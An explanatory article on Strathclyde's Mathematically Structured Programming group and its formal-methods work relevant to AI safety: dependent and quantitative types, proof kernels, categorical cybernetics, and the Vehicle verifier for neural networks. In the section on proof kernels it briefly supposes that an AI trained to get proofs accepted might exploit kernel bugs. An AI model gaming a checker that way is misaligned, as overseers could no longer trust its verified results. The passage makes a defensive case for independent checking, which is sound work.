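# Strathclyde's Mathematically Structured Programming Group and Its Work on Formal Foundations for AI Safety

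## The group, its members and the idea of programs that carry proofs

The Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group is a research group in the Department of Computer and Information Sciences at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Its members study the mathematics behind programming languages. Much of their work concerns languages in which a programmer can write a *specification*, an exact statement of what a program must do, and have a computer check that the program meets it. *Formal verification* means establishing, by proof or by exhaustive automated analysis, that a system meets its specification.

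Formal verification connects the MSP group's research on programming languages to AI safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has funded some of this work, bases its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* on the premise that AI agents now produce more code in an hour than teams of people once produced in months, and that methods for checking that code have not kept up. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), the mathematician John Baez remarked on how many of the UK's applied category theorists had joined the ARIA programme. He guessed that they had joined because software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. The MSP group had been working on mathematics of that kind for sixteen years before its ARIA grant began in September 2024.

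The group dates from 1 July 2008, according to the University of Strathclyde's *People* page, and an older *People* page lists Neil Ghani as a co-founder. Its stated vision, on the university's *Mathematically Structured Programming Group* page, is to explain computation mathematically and to design new programming languages on that basis. Its work covers type theory and functional programming, logic, and category theory. The statement mentions AI once, alongside security, as a source of problems for the logicians.

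Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg, who works on type theory and constructive mathematics, leads the group. Conor McBride works on dependently typed programming, Clemens Kupke on logics for verification and learning, and Guillaume Allais on proof automation and running typed programs efficiently. Bob Atkey has the most direct connection to AI and lists "safe and verified AI" as a current interest. Ross Horne and Jan de Muijnck-Hughes are also on the academic staff. According to the group's news list, Vikraman Choudhury joined them in December 2025 and Axel Ljungström in September 2026.

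Ghani and Jules Hedges did much to develop the group's theory of games and learning, but by December 2025 the group's page listed both as alumni. The other alumni listed include Bruno Gavranović, who defended a thesis on the category theory of deep learning in 2023, and Wen Kokke, whose interests include the verification of machine learning. Ghani has continued to collaborate with the group, publishing a paper with Nordvall Forsberg and the doctoral student Samuel Fish in July 2026.

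Most of the group's research is not about AI. Of the seventeen grants on the University of Strathclyde's *Grants* page, two have AI or machine learning in their titles: the ARIA grant and an earlier project, AISEC, with Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh. The rest funded work on subjects such as the programming language Haskell, homotopy type theory and semi-structured data. Speakers in the University of Strathclyde's *MSP101* seminar series between January and mid-September 2026 talked about infinite trees, Petri nets, quantum nonlocality and the foundations of set theory, and none of the listed talks was about AI.

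### Types that mention values

Category theory is the mathematics of things that compose. A category has objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two join into a single arrow. The way a chain of arrows is grouped doesn't affect the result, and every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing. If the objects are types of data and the arrows are programs, a program from A to B followed by one from B to C is a program from A to C. If the objects are statements and the arrows are proofs, a proof that A implies B joins with a proof that B implies C to give a proof that A implies C. A theorem about categories can therefore apply to both programs and proofs. A method is *compositional* when it derives facts about a whole from facts about its parts and how they join. When Choudhury (2025) advertised for students in *Funded PhD positions in MSP Strathclyde,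 UK*, Baez asked who in the group still worked on categories. Hedges answered with McBride's informal motto that the group's interests are type theory, category theory and "how to stop seeing them as different things".

Of the two, type theory is closer to everyday programming. A type describes a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. A type checker is a program that examines other programs before they run and rejects those that combine values wrongly. Most languages have a type for a list of numbers but can't specify in the type that the list has seven numbers. A *dependent type* can, because it can mention values, and this lets types express specifications.

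The standard example is the vector, a list whose type includes its length. Write `Vect n a` for a vector of n items of type a. There are two ways to build one. The empty vector has type `Vect 0 a`, and putting one more item on the front of a `Vect n a` gives a `Vect (1 + n) a`. A matrix with m rows and n columns is then a vector of m rows, each of them a vector of n numbers, and matrix multiplication has this type:

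```
multiply : Matrix m n -> Matrix n p -> Matrix m p
```

The letter n appears twice to express the only safety condition, which is that the first matrix must have as many columns as the second has rows. Given a 2-by-3 matrix and a 3-by-4 matrix, the checker sets m to 2, n to 3 and p to 4, so the result is 2-by-4. For a 2-by-3 matrix and a 4-by-2 matrix, n would have to be both 3 and 4, so the checker reports an error and the program never runs. NumPy, Python's usual numerical library, detects the same mistake only when the faulty line runs, which may be hours into a calculation.

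Often the programmer doesn't know the dimensions in advance because the matrices come from a file, so the program has to compare the two dimensions that must match while it runs. In a dependently typed language, a successful comparison can return a proof that they are equal, and the checker accepts the multiplication only in the branch that has this proof. A programmer who forgets the comparison gets an error at once.

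In type theory, such a proof is an ordinary value whose type is the statement it proves. A program that turns any value of type A into a value of type B is a proof that A implies B, and a false statement is a type with no values. The program must finish, because one that loops forever could be given any result type and so "prove" anything.

Programmers soon need proofs of this sort in practice. Suppose a programmer reverses a vector by moving its items one at a time to the back of a new one. The checker may then find a vector of length m + 1 where one of length 1 + m is required. Addition is usually defined by recursion on the first number, so the checker can simplify 1 + m but not m + 1, because m is unknown. The programmer has to prove by induction that the two are equal, by showing that they are equal when m is 0 and that if they are equal for one value of m, they are equal for the next.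 *Interactive theorem provers*, such as Agda, Rocq and Lean, are software for writing proofs like this one and checking every step. They are used both to prove theorems in pure mathematics and to prove that programs are correct.

### Counting how often a program uses a value

An ordinary type doesn't limit how often a program uses a value. That matters for things a program can use up, such as an open file, which should be closed once and not used again. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, requires a proof to use each assumption exactly once. Combining it with dependent types was awkward because the type `Vect n a` mentions the vector's length, n, and if a mention counts as a use, writing down the type uses up n.

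McBride solved this in a 2016 paper, *I Got Plenty o' Nuttin'*, by counting a mention inside a type as zero uses. Atkey fixed a fault in McBride's rules for substituting one expression into another, and gave the system its settled form in *Syntax and Semantics of Quantitative Type Theory* (2018). In the version programmers use, each variable has one of three marks.

A variable marked 0 may appear in types but does not exist when the program runs, so no run-time computation can depend on it. For example, a function that receives a vector with its length marked 0 cannot return that length as a number; it must count the items. The compiler can therefore delete the variable, which saves considerable memory when every tail of a long vector has its own length.

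A variable marked 1 must be used exactly once at run time, so it cannot be copied or discarded. If x has this mark, a function that takes x and returns the pair (x, x) fails the check, and so does one that ignores x. If a file handle has this mark and closing the file consumes the handle, then a program that closes the file twice or never closes it is ill-typed. The third mark allows unrestricted use.

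The checker adds up a variable's uses in different parts of a program, and one use plus another makes "unrestricted". When a program passes an argument to a function, the checker multiplies the uses inside the argument by the mark on the function's input. A variable that appears once in the argument therefore counts as unrestricted if the function may use its input many times, and as unused if the function's input has mark 0. Atkey's theory also allows other systems of marks, provided they obey suitable laws of addition and multiplication. James Wood, a doctoral student of Atkey's, developed the subject further in a thesis on type systems of this kind, defended in January 2024.

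Idris 2, a language by Edwin Brady of the University of St Andrews, has quantitative type theory as its core and makes the theory available in a compiler that people can download. Programmers write the 0 or the 1 next to a variable, and an explicit argument left unmarked is unrestricted. Idris 2 has no particular connection with AI, but it is relevant to safety because its types can describe how a program handles its inputs as well as facts about its results.

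### Who has to be trusted

The case for this work as groundwork for safe AI rests on the difference between finding a proof, which can take years and great ingenuity, and checking a fully detailed one, which is mechanical. The checker only has to confirm that each step is allowed by one of a fixed list of rules. Rocq and Lean accept a proof only if a comparatively small program, the *kernel*, has checked it this way. Mistakes elsewhere in the system, including in the parts that search for proofs, can't let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever those parts produce.

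A person can write the specification as a type and let an unknown contractor, or an AI system that nobody understands, write both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. If the kernel accepts the proof, the user does not need to know about the program's author's competence or motives. This is attractive when the author is a large neural network, whose internal workings are far harder to inspect than a proof.

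Kernels have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found, on average, one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. Human authors seldom hit such a bug by accident, but an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might be more likely to find one, so there is good reason to run important proofs through a second, independently written checker. Proof systems also let authors assume a statement without proving it, so users have to check the list of assumptions as well as the verdict. These problems are manageable, and the trusted part is still far smaller than the system it checks.

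The specification is harder to get right, and a proof covers only what the specification states. The type of `multiply` above fixes only the dimensions of the answer, so a program that always returns a matrix of zeros of the right size passes the check. A program that multiplies two square matrices of the same size in the wrong order also passes. Both would fail if a stronger type required each entry of the result to be the correct sum of products. Even that type may describe exact arithmetic while the machine rounds its numbers, and no type can establish whether multiplying these two matrices was the right thing to do.

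AI has increased the imbalance. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs far too long for any person to read. Nobody has to read such a proof of a theorem in pure mathematics, because the theorem's statement may take only a few lines and mathematicians already agree on what it means. Few requirements on an AI system can be stated so briefly and with such agreement about their meaning. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in specifying what one wants, which the kernel cannot help with.

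### A trial in measurement science

The group's work with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national institute for measurement, gives some idea of how these methods fare outside theoretical research. NPL funded McBride, Nordvall Forsberg and Ghani from October 2019 to June 2024 under the title "Trusted Systems". Keith Lines, who works at NPL, and André Videla, who was a doctoral student in the group, described three case studies from the collaboration in *Functional Programming and Dependent Types for Metrology* (2025). The examples were realistic, but none involved live software.

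One concerned the uncertainty in every measurement. When a result depends on several independent inputs, the standard rule is to multiply the square of each input's uncertainty by the square of the result's sensitivity to that input, then add the products. This requires one sensitivity for each uncertainty. Vectors whose types include their lengths enforce that pairing before any numbers are supplied.

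Another examined GravCalc, an NPL program that computes the composition of gas mixtures from the masses of their components. The version in use was written in Visual Basic 6. Lines and Videla compared how well Python, F#, Haskell and Idris guard against matrices of the wrong shape and quantities of the wrong physical dimension, such as a mass in place of a volume. They concluded that more types brought more safety and expressive power, but also raised questions about usability.

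The remaining study, on the calibration of electrical resistance, went beyond shapes and units to the structure of a whole application. Videla modelled each interface as a *container*, which consists of a type of requests and, for each request, a type of permitted responses. For instance, a request to certify a measurement must produce a PDF, while a request to store one must produce an acknowledgement. The response type is a dependent type because it varies with the request. One container can delegate to another by translating requests in one direction and responses in the other. Videla built separate components for storing, analysing and certifying measurements, each delegating to a database, and joined them into one application with either a web or a command-line interface. The checker confirms that responses match requests wherever components connect, but not that the certificate is accurate.

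Lines and Videla acknowledged that the container design, though very flexible, works only in languages with dependent types, and that those languages need better tools. They thought F#, which has built-in units of measurement, was worth exploring despite its limitations. They also pointed to LabMate, a project by McBride and others to bring types to MATLAB. They answered "Jury is still out" and then "Probably 'yes'" to the question of whether non-specialists could use the work, and asked for more case studies aimed at the scientists who do the measuring.

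## Agents and learning systems as composable two-way processes

Categorical cybernetics, a branch of applied category theory, studies processes that act on an environment while a controller steers them. A neural network in training is one example. The network produces predictions, errors come back, and the training algorithm uses them to adjust the network. A game is another example, with moves going out and payoffs coming back. Ghani, Hedges and others in the MSP group built much of this theory, often with collaborators elsewhere, to give a compositional account of such systems.

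The containers Videla used to model NPL's software have the same two-way shape, with requests going one way and responses the other. A map between containers is a more general form of the *lens*, the basic device of categorical cybernetics.

### Lenses and the chain rule

A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) is a pair of functions:

```
forward:   A -> B
backward:  A × B′ -> A′
```

A and B are types of data, and A′ and B′ are types of feedback about that data. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) treats a model's predictions as the forward flow and corrections to the model as the backward flow. The backward function takes the original input as well as the feedback, because the right correction usually depends on the input.

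Two lenses join when the output side of one matches the input side of the other. Take a lens from A to B with functions f and f*, and a lens from B to C with functions g and g*. Their composite is:

```
forward:   a        ↦  g(f(a))
backward:  (a, c′)  ↦  f*(a, g*(f(a), c′))
```

Data pass forward through f and then g, and feedback passes back through g* and then f*. Each backward function also uses the data that entered its lens on the forward pass.

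A *parametrised lens* has an extra input P, such as a network's weights, that something outside the lens can adjust. Its forward function maps P × A to B, and its backward function maps P × A × B′ to P′ × A′, so it returns feedback about the parameter as well as the input.

Suppose a network consists of a single multiplication, y = wx, where x is the input and w is a weight. The weight is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 5. The loss function, which measures how badly the network does, is ½(y − 5)². Both the multiplication and the loss are lenses whose backward functions compute derivatives:

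```
multiplication   forward:   (w, x)      ↦  wx
                 backward:  (w, x, y′)  ↦  (xy′, wy′)

loss             forward:   y           ↦  ½(y − 5)²
                 backward:  (y, l′)     ↦  (y − 5)l′
```

The forward pass gives y = 6 and a loss of 0.5. The backward pass starts with l′ = 1. The loss lens turns this into 6 − 5 = 1, and the multiplication lens turns that into 3 for the weight and 2 for the input. These are gradients. A small increase in w raises the loss by about three times as much, so training lowers w. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, the network outputs 5.1, and the loss falls to 0.005.

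A one-layer network doesn't use the input's gradient of 2, but an earlier layer would need it. Suppose x came from another multiplication, x = vu, with v = 1.5 and u = 2. That layer's lens takes the 2 as feedback and multiplies it by u to get 4, the gradient for v. Differentiating the whole formula ½(wvu − 5)² with respect to v gives (wvu − 5)wu, which is also 4. The results agree because of the chain rule. In general, turning each function into a lens and composing the lenses gives the same result as composing the functions and turning the result into a lens. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, is this composition of lenses.

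*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) builds the rest of the training procedure out of lenses too. Gavranović and Ghani, then at Strathclyde, wrote it with researchers at Mount Allison University in Canada and University College London. In the paper, the correct answer is a parameter of the loss lens. The learning rate is a lens that closes off the far end of the chain and sends back −0.1 instead of 1. The optimiser, which updates the weights, is a lens attached to the weight's port. In the example above, the optimiser receives a change of −0.3 at that port, adds it to 2 and returns 1.7.

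Replacing one lens with another gives a different training method. The forward function of the Nesterov momentum optimiser, for instance, moves the weight a little in the direction of earlier updates before the network uses it. Attaching the optimiser to the input's port instead leaves the weight at 2 and changes x from 3 to 2.8. Applied to pictures, this is called "deep dreaming", which alters an image until a trained network detects, say, a cat in it. The framework also covers circuits whose values are only 0 and 1, where adding a change to a parameter becomes the logical operation XOR.

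Cruttwell and colleagues wrote a small Python library based on this design. They trained the same model to classify handwritten digits in their library and in the mainstream library Keras, and got comparable accuracy. The similar accuracy is good evidence that the lenses carry out ordinary training correctly, but it gives no reason to expect better networks from them.

For safety, the main limitation is that the algebra takes the loss function as given. It ensures that the gradients are correct for that loss, but it can't establish that the loss measures what people want or that the trained network will behave well on inputs it wasn't trained on. Cruttwell and colleagues hoped that adding dependent types would extend "correct by construction" programming to machine learning, but they left this for future work.

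### Games built from smaller games

Game theorists usually write down a whole game and look for its equilibria. Building a large game from small ones is hard because the equilibria of the whole need not be made up of equilibria of the parts. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Compositional Game Theory* by using *open games*, which describe how players would respond in any context the game might be placed in.

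An open game has a set of strategies and, for each choice of strategies, a lens. The lens's forward function turns what the players observe into moves, and its backward function passes payoffs to whatever came earlier. Players consider what they would have received for other moves, which a lens alone can't describe, so an open game also includes a rule that picks out the best responses in each *context*. A context consists of what has happened so far and a function giving the payoff for every possible move.

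The prisoner's dilemma is a small test. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player's decision is an open game whose strategies are C and D. Neither decision passes a payoff back, because nobody moves earlier. A move satisfies the rule if no other move would earn that player more. Placing the two decisions side by side and connecting them to the payoff table gives the complete game.

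The rule for side-by-side composition tests whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium by computing player 1's context with player 2's move fixed at C. Player 1 would then get 2 from C and 3 from D, so C fails the test. If both defect, player 1 would get 0 from C and 1 from D, so D passes, and the same holds for player 2. If only one player defects, the other would gain by defecting too. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, as in the standard theory.

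When one player moves after another, composition works as it does for lenses. The earlier player's context comes from running each possible move through the later player's strategy and passing the resulting payoff back. This gives Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, but some of these rest on empty threats. Suppose a shop threatens a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door, and the rival stays out. This can be a Nash equilibrium because the shop's strategy only has to be optimal in the situation that arises, where the shop never has to carry out the threat. The stricter *subgame perfect* equilibrium rules this out by requiring strategies to be optimal in every situation that could arise.

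Ghani and colleagues said that repeated games would need subgame perfection. They also considered only strategies without randomness, although some simple games have no equilibrium in such strategies. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) added random strategies. According to *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023), later work extended the theory to Bayesian games, in which players lack some relevant information. Calculating by hand is tedious for all but the smallest open games, so researchers developed the theory alongside prototype software in the programming language Haskell.

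### Learners and players in one framework

Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Eigil Rischel, all then in the MSP group, put learners and games into one framework in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021). They replaced lenses with *optics*, in which the forward function produces an output and a stored record, called the residual. The backward function uses this record instead of the original input. In a lens, the record is a copy of the input. If the forward function involves chance, such as a die roll, the backward function may need the result of the roll, which a copy of the input doesn't contain.

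Their central object is the parametrised optic. It connects to its environment on two sides, as a lens does, and to a controller through its parameter. In a neural network, the controller is an algorithm such as gradient descent, which uses the feedback to change the weights. In a game, the parameter is a strategy and the controller is a *selection relation*, which lists the choices an agent would accept in each context. An agent that maximises its payoff accepts a choice exactly when no other choice gives a higher payoff. Two agents that choose independently accept a pair of choices when each accepts its own choice with the other's held fixed.

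Earlier open games had trouble with one agent making several decisions. Separating the game from the agents who play it solved this problem. For example, Capucci and colleagues connected both decisions in the prisoner's dilemma to a single agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs. The sum is 4 if both decisions are to cooperate, 3 if exactly one is to defect, and 2 if both are to defect. The solution therefore changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, although the moves and payoffs are the same.

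They also described a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network makes fake samples, and the other scores each sample on how fake it looks. One optimiser lowers the score for the fakes while the other raises it, so a single diagram shows both a learning system and a contest between agents.

This is useful for thinking about safety because AI systems that learn may also interact strategically. The prisoner's dilemma example suggests a practical question about whether two AI agents act as two players or as one. Modellers can express either case in the framework and derive what follows, but they have to decide which case applies. Capucci and colleagues remark in a footnote that agency is a feature of how somebody models a system, not of the system itself. An engineer who draws a trained network as a payoff maximiser has made an assumption,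 and any conclusion about the network's behaviour depends on it.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. In *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022) showed that value iteration, a standard way of improving these estimates, is the composition of optics.

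Let U be the immediate reward, f the function that gives the next state, π the policy, and β a discount between 0 and 1. For a problem without randomness, a single step under the policy is this optic:

```
forward:   x       ↦  f(x, π(x))
backward:  (x, r)  ↦  U(x, π(x)) + βr
```

The forward function moves to the next state. The backward function takes the reward expected from there on, discounts it and adds the reward for the present step. A value function V is itself an optic, one that ends the chain by turning a state into a number. Joining the step to V gives a new value function:

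```
V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(f(x, π(x)))
```

For example, suppose a corridor of three squares leads to a goal. Stepping onto the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount is 0.9, the policy is always to walk towards the goal, and V starts at 0 everywhere. Composing once gives the nearest square a value of 1. Composing again gives the next square 0.9, and a third composition gives the furthest square 0.81. These values are exact, so further compositions don't change them.

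Value iteration alternates this step with policy improvement, which changes the policy to choose the action that now looks best in each state. Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss tested an early version of the approach in 2019 by using open games to implement a model of countries deciding whether to cut emissions under the threat of climate collapse. They checked the program against one Barfuss had written in Matlab.

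One of several gaps in the 2022 paper concerned Q-learning, a popular method that uses experience, rather than the rules of the environment, to update a table of values for pairs of states and actions. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto said their account of it no longer made essential use of optics.

*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) largely filled this gap. It described each update as a change to the table, with the latest experience as a parameter, and placed that change in the backward function of a larger optic representing the learner. This optic covers Q-learning, a related method called SARSA, and deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network.

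SARSA and Q-learning differ in which next action's value they use in an update. Suppose the program has earned a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9, and the two actions available next have table values of 4 and 10. If the program explores by taking the action worth 4, SARSA updates towards 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Q-learning updates towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, because it uses the highest value whichever action the program takes. In the optic description, SARSA's learner connects to two copies of the same agent, while Q-learning's learner uses a separate internal policy for the second action.

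Other gaps remain. The 2024 paper explains why policy improvement does not arise from an optic in the way that value improvement does. The usual proof that value iteration finds the best policy relies on each step bringing value functions closer together. In 2022 Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto did not know whether optics in general could have a suitable measure of distance, and in 2024 they again left the details for later. So the framework describes these algorithms, but the proof that they converge still comes from older mathematics.

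Continuous time is a more basic difficulty. Composing processes one after another divides time into steps, and open games have the same trouble with, for example, one vehicle continuously pursuing another. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's example of balancing a pendulum on a moving cart samples the motion at intervals and uses simplified equations accurate only near the upright position. A guarantee about that model would need further argument before it applied to a real pendulum, as would guarantees about similar models of robots and vehicles.

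In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), who work outside Glasgow, call the two reinforcement learning papers an important step. They propose a categorical language for comparing the designs of whole agents, including what each design can guarantee. This is a position paper with a plan of work, so the framework's value for comparing real systems has yet to be seen.

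### Categorical deep learning and Symbolica

In 2024 Gavranović, Paul Lessard and four others argued in a position paper, *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, that category theory can handle both the constraints a neural network should satisfy and the computations it performs. One such constraint might be that rotating a picture should not change its label. They argued that existing theories deal with constraints or with computations but don't connect them well. To support their case, they derived known constraints and known architectures, or overall network designs, from the same algebra. These architectures included recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

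Deriving known designs shows that the language is broad, but any general-purpose programming language is broad too. A stronger test would be to use the theory to derive a new design and see whether it outperforms conventional ones in training. The digit experiment by Cruttwell and colleagues tested only whether lens-based code could match an existing library on an existing kind of model.

The position paper did attract money for the start-up Symbolica, as Baez (2025) recounts in *Category Theorists in AI*. George Morgan founded the company after leaving Tesla because he doubted that current deep learning could solve every problem. With $2 million from the investor Vinod Khosla, he began with an approach based on hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. The position paper turned the company towards category theory, and Khosla invested $30 million more. At the suggestion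 of Gavranović and Lessard, Morgan hired category theorists, including Ghani and Dominic Verity.

According to Baez, Morgan was never fully convinced and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists, and another resigned. Non-disclosure agreements prevent them from discussing what happened, so Baez's account is second-hand and leaves out the technical side of the dispute. The episode is weak evidence of whether the mathematics would have worked, since a company can drop an approach for many reasons.

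### Towards proofs about connected systems

These papers provide a way to describe systems made of learners and strategic agents, but none proves that a deployed AI system is safe. Such a proof would need this kind of description. It would also need a definition of safety and a method of deriving the safety of the whole system from facts about its parts.

The Cybercat Institute, whose name is short for "categorical cybernetics", has published some early work on such a method. Its blog carried a 2024 post by Hedges on running optics repeatedly, which that year's reinforcement learning paper uses, and a series by Jade Master on safety in connected systems. Master considers a machine that must stay within a set of safe states. It is straightforward in principle to check one machine alone by starting with its possible initial states, repeatedly adding every state that can come next, and seeing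 whether an unsafe one appears. But other machines may be able to change this machine's state, and still others may affect those, so the combined system may be too large to check this way.

Master proposes following each path of influence that leaves the machine and returns to it, calculating at each connection which states of the next machine could result. The machine is safe if every such path leads from its initial states back into its safe set. Master states as a theorem that this test gives the same result as checking the whole system at once, and the series contains a "half-completed proof".

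Machines that influence each other in a loop create infinitely many paths, so even with a finished proof, a practical check would need some way to cover them all in finite time. The model also pools the states of the separate machines instead of tracking combinations of them. It therefore can't represent a danger that arises only when two machines are in particular states at once, such as two robot arms reaching into the same space.

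## Vehicle: from a written requirement to a checked neural network

Vehicle is a language for stating requirements on neural networks. Atkey and Kokke developed it with Matthew Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and others outside Strathclyde. Researchers have completed several safety proofs for particular AI systems with the help of Vehicle, all for small systems, while categorical cybernetics has not yet produced such a proof. A user writes a requirement once, and Vehicle's compiler turns it into an objective for training the network, queries for a solver that checks the trained network, and a statement that a theorem prover can use in a proof about the whole system.

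### A car in a crosswind

The running example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind. Boyer, Green and Moore studied the problem in 1990 with a conventional controller. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) replaced that controller with a neural network. At each time step, the network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step, and each reading is off by at most 0.25. The goal is to prove that the car's position always stays between −3 and 3.

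The proof has two parts. One shows that the network satisfies a property, ψ, of its inputs and outputs. The other shows that *any* controller satisfying ψ keeps the car on the road. If N is the network, S the software around it, W the physical world and Φ the safety requirement, the two parts are:

```
ψ(N)     and     for every f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))
```

The second part does not depend on the network's weights, so engineers who retrain the network need to redo only the first.

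For the car, let x₀ be the current reading and x₁ the previous one. Whenever both lie within ±3.25, ψ requires:

```
|controller(x) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25
```

The quantity 2x₀ − x₁, or x₀ + (x₀ − x₁), is where the car would be after the next step if it moved as far as it did in the last one. The sum of this predicted position and the controller's output must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. With readings of x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0.5, the prediction is 1.5, so the output must lie between −2.75 and −0.25.

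The figure of 1.25 comes from the width of the road. In the model, the car's next position is the sum of four terms: the shift in the wind (at most 1), twice the current sensor error (at most 0.5), the previous sensor error (at most 0.25) and the amount by which the controller misses its target (less than 1.25). The total is therefore less than 3. If the car has been on the road for two steps running, both sensor readings are within 3.25, so ψ applies and the next position is also on the road. The car starts at the centre in still air and the first gust can move it by at most 1, so by induction it never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues wrote their inductive proof in Agda.

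Other tools automatically analyse a network together with its surroundings, but their guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred time steps, whereas the induction covers any number of steps.

### The embedding gap

Theorem provers work well for the argument about the car but poorly for neural networks. The largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover by 2025 had a few hundred neurons.

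A *neural network verifier*, such as Marabou, is a solver that decides whether a trained network satisfies a property for every input in a given range. It treats the network as a set of constraints and searches for an input that violates the property. In many networks, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the unit is linear in each case. Marabou splits the problem into these cases and solves linear inequalities in each. If no case has a solution, the property holds for the whole range. Each unit can double the number of cases, and checking a large network can take hours or days, but verifiers have handled networks with millions of neurons.

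Joining the two kinds of proof is difficult because the network's inputs are rarely in real-world units. In a later version of the car example, the software rescales positions between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1 before the network receives them. Verifiers are not designed to reason about arbitrary conversion code. In a theorem prover, somebody would have to write out the property in the network's units, perhaps for tens of thousands of inputs. In a second paper called *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) named the lack of a practical way to link properties in real-world units to properties in the network's units the *embedding gap*. The usual workaround is to write the requirement separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and rely on people to judge whether the three versions agree.

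### One specification, three translations

In Vehicle the user writes the conversion into the specification. Slightly simplified, the specification for the car is:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise x    = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

nearRoad x     = -3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and
                 -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25

cancelsDrift x = -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0
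                         + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . nearRoad x => cancelsDrift x
```

The first declaration names the network and gives its type, a function from two real numbers to one. The network is stored in a separate file, and the compiler checks that its dimensions match the declared type. The types are dependent, so the type checker also rejects a specification that refers to a third sensor reading. The property is stated in metres, and an engineer who knows about cars but not machine learning can read it.

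Networks often fail to learn such properties from data alone, so for training, Vehicle converts the property into a loss function that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. Adding this loss to the training objective helps but does not guarantee that the finished network will satisfy the property, so the verifier is still needed.

For Marabou, the compiler looks for a counterexample. It rewrites each position as 8 times the network's input, minus 4, and produces two queries. In both, the rescaled readings z₀ and z₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and y is the network's output:

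| Query | Condition that would violate the property |
|---|---|
| Output too low | 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≤ 2.75 |
| Output too high | 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≥ 5.25 |

Readings of 1 and 0.5 metres become 0.625 and 0.5625. The first query has a solution if y is −2.75 or less, and the second if y is −0.25 or more. These are exactly the outputs that ψ forbids. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies ψ.

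In the 2022 experiment, which did not rescale the inputs, the network had over 20,000 nodes. Marabou settled both queries in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. Daggitt and colleagues called a network of that size "complete overkill" for the task. The experiment is evidence that the tools work together. It does not show that the car needs a neural network, because the formula x₁ − 2x₀ satisfies ψ exactly.

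The rewriting is harder for larger specifications. VNN-LIB, the standard query language for verifiers, allows variables only for a network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler must eliminate any others. Suppose a specification concerns two quantities, a and b, and the network receives their sum z₀ and their difference z₁. The compiler must work out that a = (z₀ + z₁)/2 and b = (z₀ − z₁)/2. Doing this one number at a time becomes impractical even for small images, which have hundreds of inputs.

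In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024), Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey dealt with this by solving for whole arrays at once where possible. They compiled all ten properties of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For two other common kinds of specification, compilation time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, up to the 6,000 they tried. These times exclude the verifier's work, which usually takes longer.

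Vehicle still cannot check some requirements, because Marabou handles only linear constraints and the compiler rejects specifications that nest "for every" and "there is", such as "for every reading there is a nearby one that reverses the steering". To explain a rejection, Vehicle runs its type checker again under different rules and traces the problem to its source, which is useful because some specifications are more than 300 lines long.

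The third translation produces code for a theorem prover. It declares the controller as a function with unknown contents and states ψ as a fact about it, for use in the induction. Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, and running Marabou each time would be too slow, so Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

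### AISEC and the people behind Vehicle

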